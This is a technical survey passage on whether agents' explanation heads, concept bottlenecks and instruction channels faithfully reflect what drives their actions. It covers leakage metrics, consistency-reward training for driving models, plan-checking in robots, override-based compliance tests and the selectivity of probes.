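Suppose STRAT's text says "Inventory is empty" while the agent is carrying a key. The hidden state may be wrong, or the head may have decoded a correct one incorrectly. If the agent then walks straight to the door, the policy probably has the right information, and the sentence is a poor guide to the agent's beliefs. The text about progress has the same problem, because it is based on value estimates that don't choose the actions after training.

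Experiments on language models suggest that a belief can be decodable from a model's internal state yet have little effect on its actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) changed the internal states that encoded models' beliefs about hidden facts in games. The models' choices shifted consistently, but only slightly and unreliably. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added a direction associated with a particular action to a model's internal state. This produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Copying the whole state over 12 tokens from another run produced that run's action in 20.8% of cases. The state did influence the action, but the identified direction apparently captured little of that influence.

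These models have no explanation heads, so the percentages can't be applied to STRAT.

### The case for trusting a shared network

The two-number agent is an extreme case. In a real network, the text loss and the reward both train the layers that produce the hidden state. Those layers have limited capacity, so it is often efficient for both outputs to use the same feature. If the text loss has already trained the network to detect the key reliably, the policy may well learn to use that feature.

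Training on text also changes what agents do. Lampinen and colleagues gave agents a task they could solve by choosing an object for its colour, shape or texture. The agents mostly learned to use whichever feature their training sentences mentioned. This is the best evidence that an explanation head can bring an agent's reasons for acting closer to the reasons it gives.

However, this evidence is about training. It doesn't show that a sentence printed at a particular step gives the cause of that step's action. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly argues that comparing driving models trained with and without written reasoning can show whether the reasoning helps training, but not whether a finished model's actions depend on the content of its reasoning.

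*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some further support from language models. It found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour better than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But an explanation can predict behaviour well without identifying its cause. The sentence about the key, for example, would predict where the agent goes in 98% of episodes.

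Training a model to explain its answers can even make it rely more on misleading patterns. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested this on language models with up to 774 million parameters. The training made some models less dependent on such patterns when there was little training data, but tended to make them more dependent when there was more.

### What researchers have tested

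To test whether an agent's explanation is linked to its action, a researcher could find what in the hidden state makes the head print "left", change it so that the head prints "right", and see whether the action changes too. A random change of the same size would serve as a control.

The researcher could also change the room. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a version of this test for text. The test inserts a word into the input and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the word. If the researcher moved only the mat, the two-number agent's action would change, but its sentence would still mention only the key.

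No published study from 2024 to October 2026 appears to have run such a causal test on an explanation head in a reinforcement learning agent. The available evidence comes from related systems.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) studied explanations for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The researchers recorded 60 people explaining their moves as they played, then trained a separate network to produce similar explanations. The game-playing agent needed only a limited view around the frog, but one version of the explanation network received the whole board as input. The other version received a 7-by-7 window.

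When people compared the two versions, 48 said the explanations based on the whole board, which could mention things outside the agent's view, gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 preferred the others. The moves they judged came from human players rather than the agent, so the study couldn't measure whether the explanations were faithful to the agent. Ehsan and colleagues say the explanations don't necessarily reveal how the agent decides. An earlier paper, *Rationalization* (2017), defines the goal as explaining behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior".

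Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested language models that produce an answer and an explanation together. They point out that a large model could learn to do both well without using shared information, and they looked for signs of a connection in two ways:

1. They added increasing amounts of noise to the input. On a set of commonsense questions, the answers and explanations both held up at low levels and both broke down at about the same higher level.
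2. They found the words that mattered most to the answer, removed them and retrained the model. The explanations got worse than when random words were removed. Removing the words that mattered most to the explanation also made the answers worse.

The models passed both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The two-number agent, for example, could pass the first test because enough noise in the image would hide both the mat and the key. It might fail the second because the mat and the key are in different places. But if the policy used an object's colour and the sentence described its shape, removing the object would damage both outputs, and the agent could pass the second test too.

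The closest recent causal tests involve driving models that write their reasoning before they plan a path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the reasoning with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate. The planned paths hardly changed as long as the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) also found that removing the reasoning made little difference to planning. Unlike text from an explanation head, the reasoning in these models could in principle influence the action.

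### Repairs

If an agent's explanation is fed back into its policy, changing the explanation can change the next action. *Reason to Play* (2026) tested eight language models that could see their earlier reasoning while learning new games. They solved between 11% and 65% of levels with that reasoning and between 13% and 31% without it. The paper calls the drop uniform, but those ranges imply that at least one model did slightly better without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning also removes the model's notes on earlier steps, so the drop doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful.

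The policy may also ignore the added explanation. Lampinen and colleagues' agents did not benefit from receiving explanations as input, and the researchers suspect that an input is easier to ignore than a training target. Giving the policy only the explanation would prevent this but can reduce accuracy. On one set of commonsense questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues' model answered 90% correctly with the question and a human explanation, 85% with the explanation alone, and 53% with an explanation generated by a separate model.

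Kim and colleagues used a consistency loss to train their explanation network. They first trained and froze their driving controller, then penalised the explanation network for attending to different parts of the image than the controller did. Human judges rated 66.0% of its explanations correct, compared with 64.0% without the penalty, a difference of five clips out of 250. The judges rated whether the explanation suited the video, not whether it described what caused the controller's action. The penalty also controls only where the explanation network attends, so both networks could attend to the same car for different reasons.

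*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model trained with a reward for agreement between the scene, the model's written reasoning and its planned path. With this reward, 61.4% of outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% when the reward was for accurate paths alone, but the average path error was about 4% larger. Google's Gemini model labelled the training data for the reward and also scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini scores outputs. In a test with artificial hazards, the model's reasoning and path both responded correctly in 7.6% of 66 scenes, compared with 4.6% for an existing model, a difference of about two scenes.

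Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be fully consistent and still choose its path without using the reasoning. With an explanation head, training might achieve consistency just by changing the words to suit the action. *Why2Speak* (2026) instead gives a language model a bonus when its decision is correct and completing its reasoning changes that decision. This directly rewards decisions that depend on the reasoning, but it only works if the text is already an input to the decision. The model could also earn the bonus by starting with a bad decision and then correcting it.

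**Use joint ablation.** An ablation removes a feature from the hidden state. In a joint ablation, an engineer removes it for both outputs and compares the effects. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes how to do this in robot policies. A sparse autoencoder first splits the hidden state into features $z$. The engineer sets some of them to zero, giving $z'$, and adjusts the hidden state by the difference:

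$$h' = h + W(z' - z)$$

where $W$ converts features back into hidden-state values. If removing a feature changes the action but not the explanation, the engineer can leave it out and retrain the policy on what remains. In the two-number agent, removing $h_1$ would force the policy to learn from the key. In a real agent, this could also remove something useful that the explanation happens not to mention.

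A single ablation can miss a cause if the network stores the same information in several places. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing one feature from a language model rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. An engineer should therefore remove all known copies of the information together.

The engineer can also change the training sentences so that the correct one depends on the policy. At selected steps, a program changes one fact at a time, such as the position of the mat or the key, and runs the policy again. If the action changes only when the mat moves, the target sentence becomes "because the mat is on the left". Checking five facts takes five extra runs per selected step, and the engineer has to update the target sentences as the policy learns. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports the general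 idea. After a small amount of training on descriptions of their internal features, language models could describe those features accurately, and they explained their own computations better than other models did.

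## How information gets around the language channel

Unlike an explanation head's sentences, instructions and concept values are on the action path, but they may still give only part of the reason for an action. A concept value can carry information unrelated to its label, and a policy that also sees the observation can use information that the words leave out. The log may therefore be accurate but omit what decided the action.

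### How irrelevant concepts can reveal the answer

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". The dataset contains no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts is always "no", and a classifier that used only correct values would be right about half the time.

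A soft layer passes on probabilities, and these depend on what each digit looks like. A 9 resembles a 4 more than a 0 does, for example. Suppose the concept predictor gives these values:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is a 4" | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| "Is a 5" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

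The rule "odd if either value is above 0.08" is right for every digit except 1 and 7, which makes it 75% accurate if the digits are equally common. Yet all 16 values round to the correct answer, "no", so a test of concept accuracy would show no errors.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports 67.3% accuracy for soft values on an odd-or-even task with handwritten digits. On the artificial dataset AmbiguousBlobs, accuracy was 99.5% with soft values and 48.6% with hard values.

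The same thing could happen to the agent that has to reach left or right for a key when its only concepts are "carrying the key" and "door open". With correct values, it earns half the possible reward. But if the value for "door open" is 0.02 when the key is on the left and 0.04 when it is on the right, the action predictor can learn to use the difference and earn the full reward. Anyone reading the log would correctly conclude that the door is closed, but would not know why the agent reached right.

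Leakage can therefore be defined as performance above what the correct concept values allow. It is 25 percentage points in the table of digits and half the reward in the example with the key. A builder can estimate it in a simulator by training a second policy on the correct values. If the agent that predicts its concepts from images gets clearly more reward, and both have trained for long enough, extra information is getting through. If it gets less, leakage may still be present, because errors in the predicted concept values could offset the gain.

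### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the task from leakage between concepts. In leakage about the task, a concept value reveals more about the answer than the correct label would. In leakage between concepts, it reveals more about another concept than the labels would. Some overlap is legitimate, since an open door usually means that the agent has had the key, so their scores subtract whatever the correct labels already reveal. For concept $i$, the score for leakage about the task is

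$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted value, $c_i$ the correct value and $y$ the answer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the digit example, the correct value never changes, so $I(c_i; y)$ is 0 and all the information the predicted value carries about the answer counts as leakage.

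Parisini and colleagues compared these scores with how much accuracy each classifier lost when they replaced its predicted concept values with correct ones. This lowers the accuracy of a classifier that relies on leakage, because the correct values don't contain the extra information. Both scores tended to be higher in classifiers that lost more accuracy, and in seven of eight comparisons the link was stronger for leakage about the task.

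A classifier can get every concept right and still pass extra information through its concept values. Two classifiers of 3D shapes both got 100% of the concepts and 100% of the answers right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the correct ones, one classifier still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The second classifier's answers depended on differences between values such as 0.6 and 0.9, which both count as "yes". It was trained with a concept loss weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the first.

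An agent has no answer label, so using this score requires a substitute for $y$. The agent's own action is a poor choice. If the concept predictor wrongly reports an open door and the agent walks into it, the predicted value predicts the action better than the correct value does, even without leakage. Using the action an unconstrained baseline would take in the same state avoids this problem.

Another method tests whether the concept layer carries a particular fact that the concept list omits. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) train one small classifier to guess the fact from the correct concept labels, and another to guess it from those labels together with the values in the concept layer. Any improvement of the second classifier over the first comes from leakage. This test would be easy to run in a simulator, for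 example with the position of the key as the fact.

Concept values can also carry information that is of no use for the task. On a set of computer-generated shapes, knowing the values in an ordinary concept bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, although orientation was neither a concept nor relevant to the answer. Concept training pushes each value to include its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information.

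### Removing leakage and what it costs

Giving the concept loss more weight reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero in soft layers, and that too much weight stopped the network from learning the task. They also found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the final part of the network was too simple for the task. A builder may want a simple action predictor because it is easy to read, but if it can't combine two concepts itself, training may push the concept predictor to combine them and store the result in one of the values.

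Rounding to hard values removes the small differences between probabilities. In Parisini and colleagues' version, the action predictor also learns only from correct labels, so it cannot learn a hidden code. Rounding is less reliable if both parts train together, because the network could set an unimportant concept to the wrong value whenever the key is on the right, and the action predictor could learn what the mistake means. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may be a problem for any form of concept value.

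Almudévar and colleagues keep soft values and add an information penalty. Each concept has an internal value $z_j$, and training pulls it towards a fixed target that depends only on the correct label:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{concept}} + \gamma \sum_j \left(z_j - t(c_j)\right)^2$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the target $t(c_j)$ is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". If every closed door has a value of −3, the value can't also indicate where the key is. The method also adds random noise to the values, which hides any small differences that remain.

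The table shows the results for four sets of images. The first number in each cell is the share of uncertainty about omitted but useful facts that the concept layer removed, and the second is task accuracy.

| Images | No penalty | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Computer-generated shapes | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
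| Everyday objects and animals | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

On the robot-arm images, removing all the measured leakage cut accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%. Methods based on rounded values reached 24.2%, so 24.9% is probably close to what the concepts allow, and the other 75 points came from leakage. A low leakage score can be misleading. With the weak penalty on the computer-generated shapes, the layer removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted facts, but that was enough for perfect accuracy.

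Even the strong penalty removed hardly any leakage on the everyday images. Concept accuracy changed by no more than about half a point on either the everyday images or the birds, so the penalty did little harm to the concepts.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage makes these networks useless for most real tasks. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a network that can use only the list will then make many mistakes. He therefore defends what he calls benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions:

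- The network keeps the useful information that the concepts leave out.
- Whatever it knows about a concept is in the part that a person overwrites to correct that concept, so the correction takes full effect.

Training measures the task loss a second time with the correct concept values in place of the predicted ones. This encourages the final part of the network to give good answers when someone corrects the concepts, while the remaining values supply information the concepts lack.

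He tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A classifier that also had 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a classifier without leakage. It predicted the concepts about as well as the other classifier, and it identified more birds as the researcher corrected more concepts.

For each species, he compared the five values with the largest weights in the two classifiers. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two classifiers without leakage that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, and without the extra training loss the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the leaky classifier uses concepts in much the same way as the one without leakage. But comparing the five largest weights shows little about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, and it doesn't explain the leaky classifier's extra 26 points of accuracy.

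Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the network encodes that information in the value for the grade, a doctor can't see it, and correcting the grade would also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. They conclude that a task isn't suitable for a concept-based approach if its concept list is incomplete and nobody can extend it.

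They also argue that corrections can't rule out leakage. A classifier that gets worse when its concepts are corrected has leakage, but one that improves may have it too. In two of five datasets, they found that training with corrections had taught a type of classifier to store more information about the answer in the version of a concept that a correction selects. The correction then helps partly because it brings in that information. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss also trains a network to do well after corrections, so his method may have the same side effect.

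Which side is right depends on how the concepts are used. Espinosa Zarlenga's approach looks promising if people need to correct an accurate system, but the system's concept values don't fully explain why it acted. He replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the values in a network without leakage don't fully explain its predictions either. This seems only partly right. Such a network makes more mistakes, but each one still follows from the listed values, so an auditor can trace it. He also considers it legitimate to worry that leakage lets a network learn misleading shortcuts, but leaves this aside as a problem common to all neural networks.

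All these measurements come from classifiers. An agent may use even weaker leakage, because it sees similar states many times. If it remembers past concept values, it could average a tiny difference over 50 steps and recover information that would be too noisy to use from a single step. The closest evidence from agents comes from the game of tag, where Zabounidis and colleagues tested the extra unlabelled channel. The channel helped in the smaller games, so those policies were using information that the concepts didn't show.

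### When the executor can see for itself

Espinosa Zarlenga counts his 500 unlabelled values as leakage, but they also let information bypass the concept values. This matters to a builder because rounding the concept values or penalising extra information in them does not affect information that bypasses them.

Policies that see both the situation and the text vary widely in how much they rely on the text. An executor in the strategy game MiniRTS won far fewer games when given random instructions, but replacing the written reasoning of the driving models in *CausalDriveBench* hardly changed their paths.

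A likely reason is how much the text adds to what the policy already observes. A player in MiniRTS could reasonably attack, scout or build in the same situation, so the executor needed the instruction to select the right action. A driving model generates its reasoning text from the same camera images that its path planner receives. If the images and the car's recent motion already predict what a human driver did, training does little to make the planner use the text.

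This suggests two precautions. A builder can include training examples in which the same situation comes with different instructions and requires different actions, as HAL does when it relabels one push with several instructions. The builder can also limit the executor's view to what it needs for the current movement. A robot arm, for example, might see only the area around its gripper, so it would depend on the instruction to fetch the right object. Espinosa Zarlenga's classifiers give some indirect support for limiting the view. Those with a small bypass responded well to corrected concepts, while those with a large one hardly responded until he added the extra training loss.

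### Rewarding a driving model for consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between a driving model's text and its path through training. The model writes a description of the scene, $z_1$, a justification, $z_2$, and a manoeuvre, $z_3$, such as "yield" or "turn right". It then plans a path, $a$. In their ideal case, each stage depends only on the one before:

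$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

Their causal definition of faithfulness follows from this. If someone overwrites one stage, everything after it must change as though the model had written the new text itself. For example, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" must make the path turn right, even though the model still receives the camera images that led it to keep its lane.

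A practical model can't fully meet this definition, because "turn right" doesn't say how sharp the bend is and the planner has to see the road. It is also impractical to train a model directly on such interventions. The researchers therefore check whether the model's output is consistent in five ways:

1. The description matches the camera images.
2. The justification follows from the description.
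3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path fits the justification.

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that meets the causal definition will always pass, provided each stage follows sensibly from the one before. A model that turned right whenever it wrote "turn left" would break that assumption, so it would meet the causal definition but fail the fourth check. A model can also pass all five checks without meeting the definition. Semantic drift and bypass are therefore separate problems, and a builder has to test for both.

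Better driving may not bring better reasoning. Researchers compared Alpamayo, an open-source driving model, before and after reward training in 200 scenes. The planned path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

They then built a critic called Pinocchio to judge the five checks during training. On a sample of 100 outputs, the training labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers used these labels to train a smaller model, which reached 87% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples). The driving model's reward combined the accuracy of its path with the sum

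$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the critic gives to passing check $i$. There is also a reward for using the right format. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one drops to 0.1, it is about −2.7, so a single clear inconsistency is expensive.

The researchers trained the model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared the critic with four other rewards. In the table, path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

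| Reward | Path error | Passes all five checks | Description matches images | Path carries out manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Path accuracy only | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Reasoning that predicts the path | 5.546 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Swapped reasoning | 4.196 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% |
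| Pinocchio critic | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

The critic produced the best match between path and text, but its lead over the reward for agreeing with expert reasoning was only 3.9 points. That reward produced more accurate scene descriptions and a slightly smaller path error.

Of these rewards, the one that swaps in other reasoning is closest to a causal test, and it barely changed consistency. But the consistency scores can't show whether it made the path depend more on the text, because a consistency check doesn't change the text to see whether the path changes.

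In a separate test, Gemini added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes. It then judged whether each model's reasoning and path responded to the hazard, and whether the two responses were consistent with each other. The model trained with the critic passed this joint test in 7.6% of scenes, only about two more scenes than Alpamayo.

The separate scores are more informative about bypass. With the critic, the path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes (about 21) and the reasoning in 18.2% (about 12). So in at least nine scenes the path responded appropriately when the reasoning did not, and the planner probably got the information from the images. If the two had responded independently, both would have responded appropriately in about 6% of scenes, which is close to the joint score. The joint test is stricter than just requiring both to respond appropriately, and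 the sample is small, but the result gives little reason to think the text was guiding the path.

The critic helps catch text that contradicts the path, but the researchers acknowledge that the agent can still bypass text that is consistent with it. To find out whether the text influences the path, a builder still has to overwrite the text and see whether the path changes.

### Checking the outcome before the robot moves

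In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) study a different gap, between what a robot's written plan describes and what its movements achieve. A robot may write that it needs to pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead. It may have ignored the plan, or it may have tried to follow it and missed. Either way, someone who reads the plan will expect the wrong action.

Their robot policy learned by imitation in a simulator. On familiar tasks, a version trained on the smallest dataset wrote the correct plan every time, and most of its failures came from the movements. Their method, SEAL, adds a check while the robot is running:

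1. The policy writes a plan for the next step and samples up to ten sequences of movements.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, up to the point where the policy would write a new plan.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan and answers whether the robot has achieved it.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

If a share $p$ of the policy's samples would achieve the plan, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent samples does is

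$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With ten samples, this is 97% when $p$ is 0.3 but only 40% when $p$ is 0.05. The check can therefore help only a policy that sometimes follows its plan.

SEAL completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks, depending on the training dataset, and more than 91% when Wu and colleagues reworded the instructions or described objects differently. Success fell to 45% when they changed the camera angle and background, though they report that SEAL still led the next-best method by more than 17%. On new combinations of familiar steps, going from one sample to ten raised SEAL's success by 15%. A competing method that picked movements using a learned estimate of future reward, without checking a written plan, stayed at about 15% success on these tasks.

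The check also gives the text influence it might otherwise lack. Suppose the policy ignores its plan and reaches for the soup or the cream cheese at random. Changing "soup" to "cream cheese" in the plan still changes which sequence passes the check, and so changes what the robot does. The check uses the plan to select among the policy's movements, but it doesn't remove the bypass inside the policy.

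These results come only from simulation, where the method could predict outcomes by running copies of the same environment. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would let bad movements pass the check. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly when objects are hidden or the result depends on exactly how the gripper holds something. To save time, the method shows it only the first image of the episode and the predicted final image. A robot that completed its plan but hit something on the way could therefore pass if the final image showed no damage.

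## Testing a built-in readout and comparing it with decoding after training

To measure how much a policy relies on its plan, a tester has to change the words and the scene separately. Checking a robot's movements against the plan can prevent mistakes, but it doesn't measure this reliance. The test is easiest in a simulator that can save its state and restart from it, because the tester can then run the same situation twice with only one difference. The tester also has to replace any stored copies of earlier instructions, since an executor that reads its last five instructions may still be following an old one.

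### Five tests, in order

The first test is to overwrite the message. At moments when two instructions call for different behaviour, the tester swaps one for the other and records what the agent does. If the agent usually follows the new message, the message influences the action and has kept its ordinary meaning. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent is probably bypassing the message, although the situation may leave it only one sensible move. If the behaviour changes but doesn't match the new message, the words may have drifted from their ordinary meaning or the executor may lack the skill to carry out the instruction. Overwriting a concept value can also make it contradict another. An agent that receives "carrying the key: yes" while another value still places the key on the floor may behave oddly just because it never encountered that combination in training.

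The next test keeps the message fixed and changes the scene. While the message is "fetch the key", moving the key should change the agent's path, but moving a mat shouldn't. If the executor can't see the scene, neither move should affect the path. An agent that abandons the key when someone opens the door is choosing its goal from what it sees, so it fails the test. The result can mislead if the moved object blocks the agent's way or makes the instruction impossible. A pass also applies only to the changes the tester tried.

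The next step is to pair the executor with a person or with an instructor it has never trained with. If it follows the new partner's instructions as reliably as its usual partner's, it probably doesn't depend on a private code. If it follows them less reliably, the cause may be a private code or just unfamiliar wording, so both instructors should use the same vocabulary. The tester should count completed instructions instead of wins, because a new instructor may choose worse plans, as the replacement instructor in MiniRTS probably did.

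The next test replaces every message in an episode with a random one from the agent's usual list. If the reward hardly falls, either the agent doesn't need the content of its messages or the task is too easy to show whether it does. A large fall shows that the messages matter, but not that they keep their ordinary meaning, since random messages would also disrupt an agent that uses them as a private code. Random messages might also lower the reward just by changing too often for the agent to finish anything. Replaying the messages from a different episode is a useful control because it preserves their usual order and timing.

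Researchers can also test whether the readout helps people predict the agent's behaviour. They can show two groups the same recordings, give only one group the readout, and ask both what the agent will do several steps later, since a readout like "turn left" would give away the next move. Some recordings should come from altered scenes, such as one in which the mat is no longer beside the key. A faithful readout should help in these too, while one that is merely plausible may help in ordinary scenes but mislead people in altered ones. If the readout doesn't help at all, it may be unclear, or the scene may already make the agent's behaviour obvious.

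### From override counts to a compliance rate

Suppose a room contains a key, a door, a ball and a box. A tester restarts the agent from 400 saved moments, gives it one of four instructions at random and records which object it reaches first. The numbers below are invented.

| Instruction | Reached the object when told to | Reached it when told to go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the key" | 90 of 100 | 120 of 300 |
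| "Go to the door" | 60 of 100 | 30 of 300 |
| "Go to the ball" | 50 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| "Go to the box" | 50 of 100 | 0 of 300 |

The agent reached the right object 250 times out of 400, or 62.5% of the time, but some of those matches were accidental. Let $c$ be the share of instructions that the agent follows, and $q$ the chance that its behaviour matches an instruction it isn't following. The observed rate $p$ is then

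$$p = c + (1-c)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

The tester used the four instructions equally often and the agent always reached one of the four objects, so $q$ is 25%. The compliance rate above chance is

$$c = \frac{0.625 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.5$$

The agent follows its instructions about half the time. Testing only "go to the key" would have given 90%, even though the agent went to the key 40% of the time when told to go somewhere else. For a single instruction, the tester can subtract the last column from the middle one, which gives 50% in every row here. This difference is already the rate at which the agent follows the instruction, with no division needed, because the agent never adds to the last column when it follows an instruction to go elsewhere.

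With 400 independent trials, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Moments from the same episode aren't independent, so the tester should use one moment from each episode or calculate a wider margin.

It also helps to record how often overrides changed the behaviour at all. An agent that has swapped the meanings of "key" and "door" would respond to nearly every override involving those words, yet its compliance rate for them would be below zero. Frequent changes with low compliance suggest semantic drift or poor skill, while few changes suggest a bypass.

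### The overrides in Prism

The Go experiments in *Prism* measured changes in behaviour but not compliance. The agent's 64 concepts are numbered, unnamed clusters of hidden states, though the paper suggests adding descriptions in future work.

The groups are also somewhat arbitrary. When the researcher repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the results had an average agreement of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A more lenient measure gave 0.59. The paper argues that only the groups' numbering is arbitrary and that their strategic content is stable, but the score of 0.21 gives some reason to doubt this.

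The researcher tested the concepts by taking 500 board positions and replacing the cluster number in each with five alternatives, one at a time. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 overrides. A compliance rate can't be calculated because a cluster number such as "C16" doesn't specify an action. The test also can't reveal much about bypass, because the network that chooses the move receives only the cluster number, and the position can otherwise affect the move only by making some moves illegal. The 69.4% therefore mostly measures how often two clusters lead to different moves.

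The paper also gives a probability of $8.6 \times 10^{-86}$ of such a result if the clusters had no effect. That figure appears to come from a comparison with a 50% change rate, which is the wrong comparison because overwriting clusters that had no effect would never change the move.

The researcher then "removed" concepts one at a time by playing a random legal move whenever the concept was active.

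| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 100% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Of the other 60 concepts, removing three raised the win rate, and removing any of the rest lowered it by less than five percentage points. Making the agent move at random does more than remove a concept, so the large drop for C16 doesn't show that the agent needs to tell C16 apart from other clusters. A gentler test would assign C16's positions to the next-nearest cluster and let the agent choose its move as usual.

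Win rate is also a poor measure of what these concepts contribute. One agent, trained by imitation, put every position it met into the same cluster and still won 98% of its games against GnuGo on a small board. It presumably ranked moves in one fixed order and always played the highest-ranked legal one.

*Prism* reports a test similar to the one with an unfamiliar instructor. The researcher fed one agent's cluster numbers into the part of another agent that chooses moves. This combination won 9.2% of games with the numbers unchanged and 68.8% when an algorithm first matched similar clusters. With random matching, it won 48% on average, but individual results ranged from 0% to 96%. Since random matching can sometimes win nearly every game, one success with an unfamiliar partner doesn't prove that the two share a vocabulary.

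In the Atari game Breakout, the same method reduced an agent's reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, equal to random play. The clusters grouped frames that looked alike but required different moves depending on where the ball was heading.

### What a probe's accuracy means

Post hoc decoding avoids this kind of loss because it doesn't change the agent. But a flexible probe can learn patterns that the agent never learned, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the agent.

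Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher gives inputs random labels and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For an agent in a grid world, a researcher could randomly label each square "yes" or "no" and keep those labels fixed. If a probe predicts "carrying the key" with 95% accuracy and the random labels with 90%, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only five percentage points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is that low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the intended fact or exploited something else.

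Control tasks can also make a good probe seem unselective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that predicts each word's part of speech from a language model. The method scored 74.5% on a control task with random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective method, although another test had shown the opposite. Hidden states often identify the individual word, which probably made it easy to learn a fixed random label for each one. An agent that keeps track of its exact square could cause the same problem.

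A second control is to train the probe on the raw observation. If it does just as well, the agent hasn't made the fact any easier to read. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used this control and a random target in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* to study a network that learned chess by playing against itself. A linear probe on the middle of the trained network explained more than 75% of the variation in the scores that a conventional chess program gave to positions.

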